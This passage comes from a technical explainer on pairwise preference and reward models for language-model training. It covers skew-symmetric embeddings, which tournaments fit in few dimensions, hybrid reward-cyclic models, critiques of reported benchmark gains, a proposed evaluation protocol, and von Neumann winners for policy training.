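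For the earlier cycle with s(A,B) = 2, s(B,C) = 1 and s(C,A) = 0.6, one step of the construction gives A the vector (0, −1), B the vector (2, 0) and C the vector (−0.6, 0.5). The score for B against C is 2 × 0.5 − 0 × (−0.6) = 1, and for C against A it is (−0.6) × (−1) − 0.5 × 0 = 0.6. Two coordinates per response reproduce all three scores, whereas the first construction would use six.

This argument also yields the smallest possible number of coordinates. The rank of a table is its number of linearly independent rows. Each step lowers the rank by exactly 2, so a skew-symmetric table has an even rank, and the construction uses as many coordinates as the rank. Fewer coordinates cannot work, because a table computed from 2k coordinates has a rank of at most 2k. A Bradley–Terry table with unequal rewards has rank 2 for any number of responses, so it needs one block. A table of eight responses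 with no particular structure has rank 8 and needs four blocks. At that size, as in a large blade-chest table, the vectors can also fit all the noise in the scores.

When n is even, Zhang and colleagues use a different method to get n coordinates: they decompose the table into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix come in imaginary pairs, and the magnitude shared by each pair becomes the weight of one block, which is why they call the gate an "eigenvalue scale gate".

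### Which patterns of wins fit in one block

Often a developer mainly needs the model to predict which response in each pair is preferred, and this can take fewer coordinates than matching every score. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir, 2021) studies this problem using tournaments, which record the winner of each pair but not the margin.

A tournament fits in two coordinates exactly when it is locally transitive, meaning that for every response, the responses it beats form a ranking among themselves, and so do the responses that beat it. A tournament fails this condition only if it contains a three-way cycle and a fourth response that beats all three members or loses to all three.

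Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, which explains why a fourth response causes trouble. Applying the scoring formula to that dependence gives, for any four responses in one block,

s(B,C)·s(A,D) + s(C,A)·s(B,D) + s(A,B)·s(C,D) = 0

In a model with a single block, any four responses satisfy s(B,C)s(A,D) + s(C,A)s(B,D) + s(A,B)s(C,D) = 0. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then s(A,B), s(B,C) and s(C,A) are all positive, so the scores of A, B and C against D cannot all be positive or all be negative. D must beat at least one of them and lose to at least one, or tie with all three. A single-block model therefore cannot represent a Condorcet winner above a cycle.

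The model can represent every other pattern. Rajkumar and colleagues start from a ranking, whose vectors all fit within half a circle. Reversing one response's vector turns all its wins into losses and its losses into wins. They prove that every locally transitive tournament can be produced by reversing the vectors of some subset of the responses. Reversing a vector does not change its length, so the result also holds for the normalised model.

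The earlier set of five responses, which follow a ranking except that the last beats the first, fits on the circle at 0°, 46°, 92°, 138° and 184°. Each response is less than half a turn ahead of those ranked above it, except that the last is slightly more than half a turn ahead of the first. One block is enough even though the upset creates three cyclic triples.

For n responses, one block can produce 2^(n−1) × (n−1)! patterns of wins. With four responses, this is 48 of the 64 possible patterns. With eight responses, it is only 0.24% of the possible patterns, so one block could almost never reproduce results decided by coin flips.

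Real preferences are far more orderly. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 tournaments of 5 to 23 options, drawn from data on elections, sushi, cars and other choices, and found that 76 were locally transitive. Plain rankings also count as locally transitive, so we can infer little from this figure about how often one block captures real cycles.

They also give an upper limit on the number of blocks needed for tournaments that do not fit. For a given ranking of the responses, the limit is one more than the number of responses that beat at least one response ranked above them. If one response beats all three members of a cycle, some ranking has only one response that beats a higher-ranked one, so two blocks are enough. Among the tournaments with at most nine responses that failed the test, the limit was always four or six coordinates.

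Less is known about larger embeddings. Two blocks cannot represent one highly symmetric pattern of 11 responses together with a twelfth that beats them all. Rajkumar and colleagues suspect but have not proved that two blocks also cannot represent a similar pattern with eight responses. They know of no general method for checking whether a tournament fits in a given number of coordinates, so in practice a developer has to train models of several sizes and compare them.

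### What the expressiveness theorem leaves open

The theorem derives the vectors from a complete table of pair scores. Both constructions put a response's scores against particular other responses into its vector, so neither can produce a vector for a response that no judge has compared with anything. A trained model must produce a vector from the text of one response, without knowing the alternatives, and that vector must give the right score against all of them. The model can do this by learning which features of a text determine its vector, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

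Sparse comparisons make this harder. If each prompt has only two responses, the evidence for a cycle has to come from different prompts, as with a joint ranker.

Even when a prompt has more responses, adding blocks makes missing comparisons harder to predict. Suppose A, B and C form the two-thirds cycle, and judges have compared a new response D with A and B but not with C. If D beats A by a two-thirds majority and ties with B, the one-block identity for four responses implies that D loses to C by a two-thirds majority. With two blocks, any score between C and D is consistent with the other five scores, so the prediction depends entirely on what the network has learned from other prompts. Using few blocks helps if the preferences have that structure, but is misleading otherwise.

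The developer chooses the number of blocks, k, before training, but no fixed number suits every prompt. The gate can reduce the weight of blocks that a prompt does not need, but it cannot add any. The number of possible responses to a prompt has no practical limit, and Rajkumar and colleagues prove that representing every tournament of n responses takes at least √n coordinates. Six coordinates therefore cannot represent every pattern of preferences among 40 responses, although nothing suggests that human preferences resemble the worst case.

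Umer and colleagues argue that the best k depends on the training data, not the model. They use three blocks because adding more didn't help on the Skywork collection of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same collection and found that the best size also varied with the base model and the task, although some differences were tiny.

Umer and colleagues also report that the three blocks specialise in roughly distinguishable contrasts, such as helpfulness against verbosity and factual accuracy against fluency. These interpretations need independent evidence because, as in blade-chest models, rotating the vectors can leave every prediction unchanged. The separation between two blocks is meaningful only if the gate weights them differently on different prompts. Even then, the training labels record only which response won, without the reason.

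## Representing a clear best response and a cycle together

For many prompts, some responses are clearly better than others, while those of similar quality may form cycles. Huang and colleagues compare this to the board game Stratego, where a piece captures any piece of lower rank. The mine is an exception because it destroys the top-ranked marshal but loses to the low-ranked miner. Since the marshal captures the miner, the three pieces form a cycle inside an otherwise strict ranking.

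In the simplest case, A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats all three. A single block cannot represent this case because it would violate the identity for four responses. The geometry of the circle shows why.

### Why the circle has no room for a winner

A response beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so D can beat A, B and C only if all three lie in the half-circle anticlockwise from D. But if A, B and C form a cycle, the anticlockwise steps from A to B, B to C and C back to A are each less than half a turn and add up to a full turn. No half-circle can contain all three, so D cannot beat them all.

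Suppose A, B and C are 120° apart. If we place D so that it beats A by 1, the largest possible raw score, it loses to B and C by 0.5 each. Moving D changes the three scores, but they always sum to zero because the embeddings of A, B and C average to (0, 0). Lengthening D's vector multiplies all three scores by the same factor, so it cannot turn a loss into a win.

The same argument works with any number of blocks. If some weighted average of the responses' embeddings is zero, the same weighted average of D's scores against them is also zero, so D cannot beat them all. If no weighted average is zero, some vector for D beats every one of them. Rajkumar and colleagues use a form of this condition to find patterns that embeddings of a given size cannot represent. For every three-way cycle on a circle, some weighted average of the embeddings is zero, but adding a block can prevent this.

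### Adding a separate reward

Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a scalar reward to the preference embedding. One language model reads the prompt and a response, and three small layers use its hidden states. One outputs a reward r, another outputs a unit-length embedding, and a gate reads the prompt and gives each block a weight w. The model clips the reward to a range from −δ to δ, so any value above δ becomes δ. For a single block, the pair score is

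s(A,B) = { C1·[r(A) − r(B)] + C2·w·(a1·b2 − a2·b1) } / 0.1

C1 and C2 set the balance between the two terms, and 0.1 is the temperature. With k blocks, the embedding term is a weighted sum over the blocks. The model still runs only once per response and outputs 2k + 1 numbers.

Suppose C1, C2 and w are all 1, and A, B and C have rewards of 0 and embeddings 120° apart, so they form a cycle as before. If D has a reward of 0.7 and the embedding that loses to B and C by 0.5, its total against each of those two is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The pair score is then 2, which gives D an 88% chance of being preferred. A reward lead above 1 would make D beat all three whatever its embedding, because the embedding term cannot exceed the largest block weight.

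Rewards can also separate whole groups. For example, three good responses can form one cycle and three bad responses another, with both groups using the same three points on the circle and the good group having a higher reward.

### The decomposition theorem

Huang and colleagues justify the two terms with a theorem from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), which studies how to train game-playing agents when no agent is best. The theorem extends the split between ranking and circulation to infinitely many players, given a probability distribution over them. A response's rating f(A) is its average score against responses drawn from that distribution, and the cyclic part is what remains of the score after subtracting the difference in ratings, s(A,B) − f(A) + f(B).

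The cyclic part averages to zero for every response, so each response's wins are balanced by its losses. Averaging this remainder over B turns the first two terms into f(A) − f(A) and the third into the average rating, which is zero because s(A,B) and s(B,A) cancel.

Huang and colleagues prove that the split is unique, but only for a fixed distribution. Take the earlier cycle with s(A,B) = 2, s(B,C) = 1 and s(C,A) = 0.6:

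| Response | Rating if all three are equally common | Rating if C makes up 60%, A and B 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| B | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| C | −0.13 | −0.08 |

No preference has changed, but B moves from last to first because it beats C, which is now the most common opponent. The hybrid's reward can therefore become outdated as the policy's responses change, just as a Bradley–Terry reward can.

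Whether one response clearly wins can also depend on which responses the developer has collected. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper always wins.

### Ranking information in the embeddings

The theorem guarantees that a split exists, but a trained model may not put the ranking in its reward and the cycles in its embeddings. For the model to separate them this way, the embedding term must average to zero for every response. Because this term is linear in each embedding, a response's average embedding score against the population equals its score against the population's mean embedding. The term is therefore purely cyclic if the mean embedding is zero, which Huang and colleagues call the zero-mean condition.

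They enforce unit length and assume that the embeddings are spread evenly across all directions, which would make their mean zero. Unit length alone does not guarantee a zero mean, since the vectors could all point in nearly the same direction.

The trained embeddings violate the condition. Huang and colleagues report a mean embedding of about (0.13, −0.51) for a one-block model based on Gemma 2B and trained on the Skywork comparisons. They accept that the embedding term may capture some of the ranking.

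The length of the mean embedding gives a lower limit on how much of the model's "cyclic" term is ranking. If m is the mean embedding and M is the average of each embedding times its own transpose, then with one block, the ranking's share of the squared scores is mᵀM⁻¹m. Since every embedding has length 1, the eigenvalues of M add up to 1, so this share is at least the squared length of m, which here is 0.13² + 0.51² = 0.28. Ranking therefore accounts for at least 28% of the squared scores from the "cyclic" term, and the true share could be much higher.

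The condition must also hold for each prompt separately, because judges compare responses to the same prompt. An overall mean of zero is not enough, since nonzero means for different prompts could cancel.

The labels "ranking" and "cyclic" can be badly misleading. Suppose a model with C1, C2 and w equal to 1 produces these outputs:

| Response | Reward | Angle of embedding | Rating from the embedding term | Reward plus rating |
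|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.504 | 0° | 0.504 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 35° | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.504 | 70° | −0.504 | 0 |

The rewards rank C first and A last. The embeddings all lie within half a circle, so they also form a ranking, with A first and C last. The two rankings almost cancel when added together, leaving a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a raw score of 0.069, or a two-thirds majority. Someone who read the rewards as general quality would wrongly conclude that C is the best response.

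A developer can correct this after training without changing any prediction. For each prompt, the developer samples responses and computes their mean embedding m. Each response's embedding score against m is multiplied by C2/C1 and added to the reward that the model uses in the pair score, whether clipped or unclipped. The developer then subtracts m from each response's embedding. In the example, all three rewards become zero and the embeddings contain only the cycle. The correction matters most if the developer wants to interpret the two terms or change their balance during policy training.

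### Whether plain embeddings can do the same

Huang and colleagues argue that the General Preference Model, which has no separate reward, cannot always represent a dominant response alongside a cycle. They claim in a theorem that a plain embedding needs more than one block to represent a cycle and a response preferred to everything in it, and that no fixed number of blocks is enough for arbitrary cycles.

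The claim about one block is correct, and a second block solves the problem for a simple cycle. It holds a reward and a constant, (r, c), as in the embedding version of Bradley–Terry:

| Response | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| B | (−0.3, 0.52) | (0, 0.8) |
| C | (−0.3, −0.52) | (0, 0.8) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Every vector has length 1, so the normalised model can use them. A, B and C have the same second block, which adds nothing to the scores between them, and the first block makes each beat the next in the cycle. D's first block is zero, so only the second block affects its scores. With equal block weights and a temperature of 0.1, each response in the cycle beats the next with a probability of 83%, and D beats each of them with a probability of 92%. The average of A, B and C is no longer zero, because all three have 0.8 as their last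 coordinate.

The proof of the other claim has a gap because it rules out a winner for only one embedding of a cycle, whereas the theorem says that every embedding of some cycle rules one out. The proof spaces n responses evenly around a circle, repeats the same coordinates in every block, and shows that no vector for D can beat them all once n is large enough. But repeating the coordinates makes no use of the extra blocks, and Huang and colleagues' own two-block construction gives the same wins and losses while allowing a vector for D that beats every response in the cycle.

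Whether the theorem is true depends on what "arbitrary cycle" means. If it means only that each response beats the next and the last beats the first, the theorem is false, because two blocks are enough for a cycle of any length.

The theorem is true if the results between all the other pairs can also be arbitrary. Rajkumar and colleagues' lower bound implies that k blocks cannot represent every pattern of wins among more than 4k² responses, even when no response is dominant. The hybrid also has a fixed number of blocks, so it cannot represent every pattern among a large enough set of responses. A high reward can put D above the other responses, but it cannot help the embeddings represent the pattern among them.

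Matching exact scores is even harder. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a loop of n players in which each beats the next and all other pairs tie. The table of scores has rank n − 1 when n is odd and n − 2 when n is even, so a loop of eight responses needs six coordinates, or three blocks. Spacing the eight evenly on one circle gives the right winner between neighbours, but each response also beats those two and three places ahead instead of tying with them.

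If a set of responses fits in k blocks, one more block is enough to add a dominant response D. In the new block, the existing responses get (0, 1) and D gets (r, 1). D has zeros in all the other blocks. The hybrid does the same with a separate reward. Huang and colleagues note that the hybrid is a plain embedding of the form [r, c, v], where v is the original embedding and c is a constant. They count 2k + 1 dimensions because the model does not have to learn c.

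A hybrid with k blocks should therefore be compared with a plain embedding with k + 1 blocks. The hybrid may still be easier to train, because the network does not have to learn to keep one coordinate constant. The unit-length rule also does not apply to the hybrid's reward, whereas a normalised plain embedding may need an extra padding block to reproduce the hybrid's scores exactly.

### Choosing the blocks, clipping range and weights

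It is sensible to start the hybrid with one block. A single block is enough to represent any number of quality levels with a simple cycle at each, as long as the rewards separate the levels. More blocks make missing comparisons harder to predict, so a developer should add another only if it lowers the loss on held-out comparisons.

Huang and colleagues say that a large enough reward can always override the cyclic term, but clipping can keep rewards too small to do so. With C1, C2 and the largest block weight equal to 1, a response at the upper limit δ is certain to beat only those with rewards below δ − 1. If δ is 2, that covers every response with a reward under 1. If δ is 0.5 or less, it covers none, because no two rewards can differ by more than 1. A dominant response might still win in that case, but only if the embeddings keep the cyclic term from outweighing its reward advantage.

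A narrow range can also remove differences between rewards. Two responses whose unclipped rewards both exceed δ get the same reward, so only the embeddings can distinguish them. Clipping also blocks the gradient through those rewards, making them harder to correct during training. The paper gives no value for δ, so a developer could start with a wide range and check how many rewards reach its limits.

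The weights C1 and C2 determine whether a cyclic component produces a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that three items with equally spaced scores form a cycle only if the cyclic part is more than twice the gap between neighbouring scores. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0.05, 0 and −0.05, and the embedding term adds 0.12 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. C then beats A by 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, or 55% of the time, and the three form a cycle. Doubling C1 after training reverses that result, so A beats C 69% of the time.

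Setting C1 before training has less effect, because the network can offset a doubled weight by halving its rewards. C1 then matters mainly because rewards are clipped, so the reward term cannot exceed 2·C1·δ. The gate can offset a change in C2 in the same way, unless its weights must sum to 1, as in Zhang and colleagues' released code for the plain model.

In that case, a single block always has a weight of 1, and C2 sets how strong the cycles are. With equal rewards and C2 = 1, if the majorities in a cycle are equal, they must be 99.98%. Milder cycles then require rewards and embeddings that partly cancel, as in the 35° example. Setting C2 to 0.08 gives two-thirds majorities directly, with the embeddings 120° apart and a mean of zero. A developer whose data contain only mild cycles should therefore try values of C2 around 0.1 and compare the held-out loss with that of a model trained with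 C2 = 0, which is plain Bradley–Terry with clipped rewards.

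## Testing the models on cyclic and ordinary comparisons

In theory, preference embeddings and hybrid models can represent cycles that a scalar model cannot. Experiments are needed to test whether these models learn those cycles in training, and whether they predict ordinary comparisons at least as well as a scalar model.

### Cycles built from separate ratings

Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts and 256,000 responses from 17 language models. GPT-4, not people, rated each response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB*.

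The researchers looked for sets of three responses to the same prompt that would form a cycle if a different criterion decided each comparison. For example, A might have a higher honesty rating than B, B a higher truthfulness rating than C, and C a higher helpfulness rating than A. In the dataset, A is then preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers built four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each, leaving out a different one of the four criteria each time.

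They trained models based on Gemma-2B for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with two epochs for ordinary comparisons:

| Criteria that decide the three comparisons | Bradley–Terry | Preference embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
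| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A scalar model can get at most two of the three pairs right in a three-way cycle, so its accuracy cannot exceed two-thirds. This limit is a better baseline for Bradley–Terry than the random guess used in the paper's abstract, which fits only the third dataset. If the test includes every pair, an accuracy of 62.4% means that the model got two of the three pairs right in about 87% of triples, whereas a random ranking would do so in half. Bradley–Terry therefore came close to the scalar limit on three of the datasets. The embedding model exceeded that limit by 33 points.

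### What the perfect scores measure

Zhang and colleagues say they measured accuracy "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs", but it is unclear how the test pairs relate to the training pairs. Bradley–Terry's scores of 50% to 63% do not fit training on two comparisons from each cycle and testing on the third. A scalar model that had learned A over B and B over C would predict A over C, so it would get the third comparison wrong almost every time.

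The embedding's perfect score would also be surprising. On a circle, the loss for the first two comparisons is lowest when A and B are 90° apart and B and C are another 90° apart. A and C are then opposite each other, so they tie. The model would need some other source of information to choose C every time.

The test pairs may also have come from different triples on the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so any two triples for a prompt share at least two responses. The model would still have trained on most of the test responses, 50 times each.

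On either reading, the test shows that the embedding can store these cycles and that training can find a solution, but not that the model recognises cycles on new prompts. A perfect score is more likely to come from memorisation, since embeddings based on the same language model get only about 80% of ordinary pairs right.

A model could in principle generalise, because the construction gives each place in the cycle a typical profile. In the first dataset, A has a higher honesty rating than B and a lower helpfulness rating than C. A model could learn to put honest but unhelpful responses at one point on the circle, and the other two profiles at two other points. Testing on new prompts would show whether it had learned this, though the rule would still be one the researchers chose.

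The test also does not show that people have cyclic preferences. GPT-4 never compared two responses as a whole, and adding up the four ratings it gave each response would always produce a ranking, possibly with ties. The cycle arises because the deciding criterion changes from one pair to the next.

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples that they say form cycles without a change of criteria. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi, and the supposed cycle is A over B, B over C, and C over A. The ratings for A, B and C add up to 14, 13 and 17, and C is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria. They suggest that B might still beat C because some evaluators would prefer a response that discusses the right institution. They report no votes for these comparisons, and their reasons differ from pair to pair.

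### A dominant response above a cycle

Huang and colleagues extended this test to check their hybrid model. They again took three UltraFeedback responses that form a cycle across different criteria, then added a fourth rated higher than the others on all the selected criteria. Each prompt has six comparisons, three within the cycle and three that the fourth response wins.

Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75%, levelled off, and then rose towards 100%. The plateau would be expected if a model had found the dominant response but was still guessing within the cycle, because it would get three comparisons right and, on average, half of the other three, or 4.5 out of 6.

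A scalar model could do better than 75%. By putting the dominant response first and ranking the other three, it could get five of the six comparisons right, or 83%. A one-block embedding has the same limit, because it cannot represent a winner above a cycle and must get at least one comparison wrong. Huang and colleagues report that this embedding failed to learn the cyclic structure, as expected from its geometry.

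The hybrids found the dominant response faster than a two-block embedding and reached higher final accuracy. Two blocks are enough to represent this pattern, so the embedding probably does worse because it has to learn the separate reward that is built into the hybrids.

This is useful evidence for the hybrid's design, but it shares some limits with the earlier test. The cycles are artificial, and Huang and colleagues do not describe keeping any prompts out of training.

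### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

For ordinary comparisons, both teams trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues trained their own versions of all the models, using code based on Zhang and colleagues' release. This makes their Bradley–Terry and embedding results a partial replication, though not one with independent code. The table gives average accuracy over the benchmark's four categories:

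| Model | Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues, Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.85% | 79.76% | 90.56% | 90.46% |
| Embedding, 2 coordinates | 80.33% | 80.99% | 91.37% | 91.14% |
| Embedding, 4 coordinates | 80.43% | 80.79% | 91.60% | 91.08% |
| Embedding, 6 coordinates | 82.29% | – | 91.86% | – |
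| Embedding, 8 coordinates | 81.00% | – | 91.90% | – |
| Hybrid, 2 coordinates and a reward | – | 82.20% | – | 91.84% |
| Hybrid, 4 coordinates and a reward | – | 81.78% | – | 91.99% |

Zhang and colleagues' largest gains were 7.44 points on Gemma-2B and 1.34 on the larger model. In Huang and colleagues' replication, the largest gains were 1.23 and 0.68 points, partly because they did not try embeddings with six or eight coordinates. But even with two coordinates, the gain on Gemma-2B was 5.48 points in the original study and 1.23 in the replication.

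The original team has also reported different sizes for the gain. An earlier workshop version by Zhang and colleagues reports a margin over Bradley–Terry of up to 9.1%, while their model card on Hugging Face reports up to 2.31%. These figures may refer to different base models, so they are not direct replications of one another.

Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark on which a model usually has to pick the best of four responses:

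| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Embedding, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| Embedding, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 coordinates and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 coordinates and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The plain embedding did worse than Bradley–Terry in three of four comparisons. The hybrid did better in all four, by 0.57 to 1.70 points, but not in every category. In mathematics, the smaller hybrid based on Llama scored 60.1%, against 64.5% for Bradley–Terry.

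Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties category, whose items have several equally valid answers. The smaller hybrid scored 74.51% with Llama, against 73.53% for both Bradley–Terry and the best embedding. All the scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to be one item out of 102. With Gemma-2B, the hybrid's lead over the best embedding is also one item.

The percentages in the other categories are consistent with sizes of 160 to 495 items per category. With these sizes, the sampling error of a single model's average is about 1.3 points for Gemma-2B and 1.2 for Llama. The error in the difference between two models may be smaller, because they are tested on the same items, but calculating it requires each model's results on every item. Without those results, a lead of about one point is only weak evidence that one model is better.

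### Why better scores do not demonstrate cycles

A scalar model could judge every item on RewardBench correctly, because it only has to give the good response in each pair a higher reward. On the standard items of RewardBench 2, it has to score the correct answer above three wrong ones. Neither task requires a cycle, so higher accuracy does not show that a model has learned to represent one.

The ability to represent cycles could still help indirectly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that preferences among concise, detailed and cautious answers form a cycle, and that each prompt has only one pair. A scalar model could memorise every training pair by giving the same type of answer different rewards on different prompts. On a new prompt, though, it scores each response without using the other as input. If the prompt gives no clue to the other response's type, the scalar model will be right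 on at most two of the three kinds of comparison, while an embedding could be right on all three. But a test on separate pairs does not separate this benefit from any other improvement in training.

For Gemma-2B, a weak baseline is a simpler explanation for most of the reported gain. The Bradley–Terry baseline scored 67.3% in the Chat category in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but 81.6% in the replication. That 14-point difference is larger than the embedding's reported 12-point gain in the same category.

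The temperature might explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues give the Bradley–Terry loss without one, whereas Huang and colleagues divide the scores of all their models, including Bradley–Terry, by 0.1. A scalar model can in principle make up for a missing temperature by learning rewards ten times as large, but it may not reach them in two epochs at a learning rate of 0.000002. Neither paper tests this effect separately. The Llama baseline scored almost the same in both papers, so the temperature would have to matter mainly for the smaller model.

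The embedding's extra outputs may also help the language model learn useful features, even if the final preferences form a ranking. Limiting the vectors to unit length could reduce overfitting by preventing extreme scores. Ablations, which change one part of the model at a time, give some evidence on both possibilities.

### Changing the dimension, the gate and the length

More coordinates did not reliably improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with six coordinates for Gemma-2B and eight for Llama, where eight beat six by only 0.04 points. In the replication, two coordinates did slightly better than four for both base models. Zhang and colleagues tried four numbers of coordinates and report whichever scored best on the benchmark itself, so chance variation also raises their headline figures.

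They also trained embeddings without the gate, without the unit-length rule, and without either. Averaging their RewardBench results over the four sizes gives:

| Version of the embedding | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, unit length | 81.0% | 91.7% |
| Gate, any length | 81.6% | 90.5% |
| No gate, unit length | 80.5% | 90.9% |
| No gate, any length | 81.0% | 91.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unit length consistently improves models with a gate. This is true for Llama, but unit length lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy at three of the four sizes. Even the worst combination for Gemma-2B scored well above their Bradley–Terry baseline, so neither the gate nor the unit-length rule can explain most of that gap.

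These results also give a rough estimate of training noise. In the released code, a gate has no effect on a model with one block. If that was also true in the experiments, any difference between the one-block models with and without a gate comes from chance in training. The four differences are 0.06, 0.82, 0.29 and 0.76 points, which give a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for one run, or 0.6 for the difference between two runs.

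By this estimate, the 4.9-point gap between the two Bradley–Terry baselines on Gemma-2B is too large to be chance, which suggests that their setups differed. The embedding's 1.23-point gain in the replication is about two standard deviations. Most of the differences between embedding sizes are too small to interpret.

The hybrid's ablation results are similarly mixed. Huang and colleagues removed the gate, the limit on rewards, and the unit-length rule one at a time, for two base models at two sizes each. Nine of the 12 removals lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 and three raised it, with effects from −1.14 to +0.58 points. The paper's highest Llama score, 71.25%, came from the larger hybrid without the unit-length rule. None of these ablations removes the cyclic term from a trained hybrid while keeping its ranking, which would be the most direct test of what that term contributes.

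### A protocol for testing pairwise models

A better test would use prompts for which several judges have compared every pair among at least three responses. Holding out whole prompts would keep the test responses out of training. The test set may have to be large. If 2.86% of triples are cyclic, as in the trio where GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles, the developer would need about 3,500 triples to find 100 cyclic ones.

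The developer can split the judges' votes on each test pair in half, using one half to identify the cyclic triples and the other to measure accuracy. Using the same votes for both would overstate the number of real cycles, because some triples look cyclic only by chance. Even a perfect model would then appear to fail on those triples.

A useful measure for cyclic triples is how often a model gets all three comparisons right. A scalar model never does. Random guessing succeeds one time in eight, and a model that gets each pair right independently 80% of the time succeeds 51% of the time. The developer should report transitive triples separately, because a model that predicted cycles everywhere would do well on cyclic triples but never get all three comparisons right on a transitive one.

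Accuracy does not show whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match the judges' vote shares. Suppose the true majorities in a cycle are two thirds, and a one-block embedding with a temperature of 0.1 places the responses 120° apart. The model predicts every majority correctly but gives each one a probability of 99.98%. Its average loss is 2.89, compared with 0.69 for a scalar model that predicts 50% and 0.64 for the true probabilities. A developer should report the held-out loss as well as accuracy, and check that responses with a predicted probability of about 70% get about 70% of the votes.

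The test should also score each pair in both orders. For a joint ranker, this reveals position bias. An embedding or hybrid model should return exactly the opposite score when the responses are swapped, so any other result points to a bug.

The scalar baseline needs the same language model, training data and amount of tuning as the pairwise model. Tuning includes trying several temperatures and learning rates. The developer can also match the size of the final layers by having the scalar model compute as many intermediate values as the embedding contains, then combine them into one reward with a small nonlinear layer. The developer should use validation data to choose the number of blocks before looking at the benchmark.

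A strong scalar baseline also matters because the simpler model can be more accurate when preferences form a ranking. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward estimate that pools all comparisons with one that estimates each pair separately. With K responses and the same number of annotations, the upper bound on the error is larger for the separate estimate by a factor of order √K.

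For example, suppose each of the 28 pair scores among eight responses has an independent error of the same size. If the true scores are differences in rewards, estimating the rewards from all 28 scores halves the standard error for each pair. An embedding also shares information between pairs through its network, so it should be at less of a disadvantage than separate estimates would be.

To find out whether cycles caused an improvement, the developer can remove the circulation and measure accuracy again, as with a joint ranker. This requires at least three responses per prompt. If a benchmark has only two, the developer can sample more, since the model can score them without new votes.

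Developers can also use two measures from *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models: how often a model ranks the preferred response first among four candidates, and whether its ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased. A model can choose the right response and still produce unstable rankings. For a pairwise model, developers can check whether each predicted cycle keeps its direction when the prompt is paraphrased, because a cycle that reverses after a small change in wording is probably noise.

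The developer should train every model several times with different random seeds, which change the initial weights of the new layers and the order of the data. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points per run, training each model five times instead of once reduces the standard error of the difference between two models from about 0.6 points to 0.26. This covers only training noise. To estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test items, the developer can resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's comparisons together because they share the same responses.

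## Training a policy when no response is best

A pairwise preference model scores a response only against another response, so to train a policy, the developer has to choose an opponent, which is a policy that supplies the other response in each comparison. A response's reward is its average result against that opponent. When preferences form a cycle, the choice of opponent largely determines what the policy learns to write.

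### A fixed opponent can hide the best response

The simplest opponent to train against is a policy that stays fixed throughout training, usually the reference model. As an example, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Azar and colleagues that maximises the chance of beating a fixed opponent, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

This approach can miss a Condorcet winner even if the preference model is perfect. Take the earlier transitive example with majorities of 55%, 55% and 95%, and an opponent that writes each response a third of the time:

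| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53.3% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 95% | 63.3% |
| C | 45% | 5% | 50% | 33.3% |

Training therefore favours B, as a Bradley–Terry model does. If the developer only wants to beat the old policy as often as possible, B is the right choice. But a competing policy that always wrote A would beat the new policy 55% of the time.

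Updating the opponent solves the problem. Against a policy that always outputs B, A wins 55% of comparisons and C wins 5%, so the next round of training favours A. Against a policy that always outputs A, B and C each win only 45%, so further training keeps the policy on A.

### The von Neumann winner

The general version of this idea is a two-player game. One player chooses a policy π, the other chooses a policy π′ to beat it, and the first player looks for the policy with the best worst case:

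π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the chance that a judge prefers a response from π to a response from π′. The solution is the von Neumann winner, which Munos and colleagues call the Nash equilibrium of the preference model. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Because the two players have the same options, the von Neumann winner's worst-case win rate is exactly 50%. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always produces that response.

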